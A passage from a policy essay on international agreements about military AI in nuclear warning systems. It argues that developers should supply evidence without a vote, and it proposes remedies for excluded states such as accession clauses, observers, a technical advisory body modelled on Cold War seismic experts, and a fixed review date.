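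The argument also fails where governments are not elected. The leaders of China and North Korea did not win competitive elections, but that does not transfer their authority to a company, which nobody elected either. It does give an engineer or a firm a stronger moral reason to refuse to help build a system, but refusing is different from claiming a right to decide how a country commands its weapons.

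The best reason to hear from developers is that they know how their models fail. Chesterman notes that by 2022, private industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in a Stanford University index. Governments that negotiate without the companies may agree to tests that an unreliable model can pass. Developers' knowledge justifies asking them for evidence but not giving them a vote, just as an aircraft maker has to report an engine fault but does not decide where the air force flies.

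A developer that depends on one government probably cannot speak independently. Chesterman thinks today's technology giants rival the power of the East India Company, which once controlled half of world trade and had its own army. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic suggests that this comparison works poorly for military AI, where the customer can punish the supplier. Chesterman himself acknowledges that some authoritarian governments co-opt technology companies. A DeepSeek engineer who publicly contradicted Beijing on nuclear policy would probably take a much greater risk than Anthropic's executives did.

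A company's statements may still be useful if negotiators consider whose interests they serve. If the Pentagon wants to buy a warning tool and the supplier says it is too unreliable, the supplier is speaking against its own interest and deserves to be believed. The same supplier's assurance that the tool is reliable would be much weaker evidence. A company's claim that a competitor's model is unsafe needs independent testing before anyone relies on that claim.

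Developers also lack the accountability that a larger role would require. They answer to their owners, their customers and the courts of their home country, none of which can speak for the people a false alarm would endanger. A panel that included companies from several countries would be less American but still unrepresentative of those people.

Each party to an agreement could use national law to require its AI suppliers to report serious faults to a national authority, which would share only the general type of fault with the other parties. Military operators would also have to report faults, because suppliers may not see what happens to their models on classified networks and would miss many failures in use.

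### Remedies for those left out

The easiest remedy is for the parties to extend their promises to countries that have not signed. The United States, China and Russia could promise to keep their autonomous cyber tools from attacking any country's nuclear command, not just one another's. They did something similar in 1995, when each of the P5 promised not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none, although only China's promise had no exceptions.

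Such a promise could have legal force in a treaty, because the Vienna Convention lets the parties create a right for an outside country. If they intended the right to last, they cannot withdraw it without that country's consent. A political statement would not be legally binding, so outside countries would have to rely on embarrassing the parties into keeping the promise.

An accession clause would let other countries join later. The best precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated among themselves and then opened to all countries. It ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which had spread fallout around the world. More than 100 other countries joined, but China and France never did.

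Countries that joined the same treaty later have less power over it than the founders, because an amendment needs a majority that includes all three original parties. In 1991 other members forced a conference on extending the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain opposed this, and either could block it. A country that joins a three-power statement on AI should therefore get the same say over amendments as the founders, because otherwise its accession would mainly give them another signature to cite.

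Giving other countries observer status would improve participation before a text is final. Observers can usually speak but not vote. The United States, China and Russia would not admit Mexico or Indonesia to a discussion of how their warning networks work. But they could hold separate sessions on the agreement's wording, which would not require revealing secrets, and let a few countries chosen by the General Assembly attend. If the negotiating governments chose the observers, they would probably choose friendly countries.

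Reporting duties work best if the questions are specific and harmless to answer. A government could state which decisions it reserves for people, whether it requires confirmation from outside the AI system before treating a warning as real, and whether it includes deliberately wrong advice in officers' training exercises. Outsiders could not check all the answers, but they could compare them across countries and notice when a government changed or withdrew one.

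A technical advisory body could use developers' knowledge without making them parties to the agreement. One Cold War model is the group of scientific experts that disarmament negotiators in Geneva set up in 1976 to work on detecting underground nuclear tests. Its members came from both blocs and from neutral countries. The group developed and tested methods for exchanging seismic data, and its work helped shape the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. A similar group on AI could design tests for automation bias or shared faults while politicians were still debating definitions.

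Seismologists could study waves from real tests at their own stations, but AI specialists would have to work with invented alerts and publicly available models. Developers could submit evidence, but academics and government scientists from many countries should write the conclusions and disclose who pays them. Including countries without nuclear weapons would also give them their own experts, so they would rely less on what American or Chinese companies told them.

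The most useful addition to a three-power statement would be a fixed review date, perhaps after three years. Any UN member could submit proposals before the review. The three powers could reject every proposal, but they would have to answer each one in writing and give a reason for any refusal, so other governments could judge whether secrecy really explained it.
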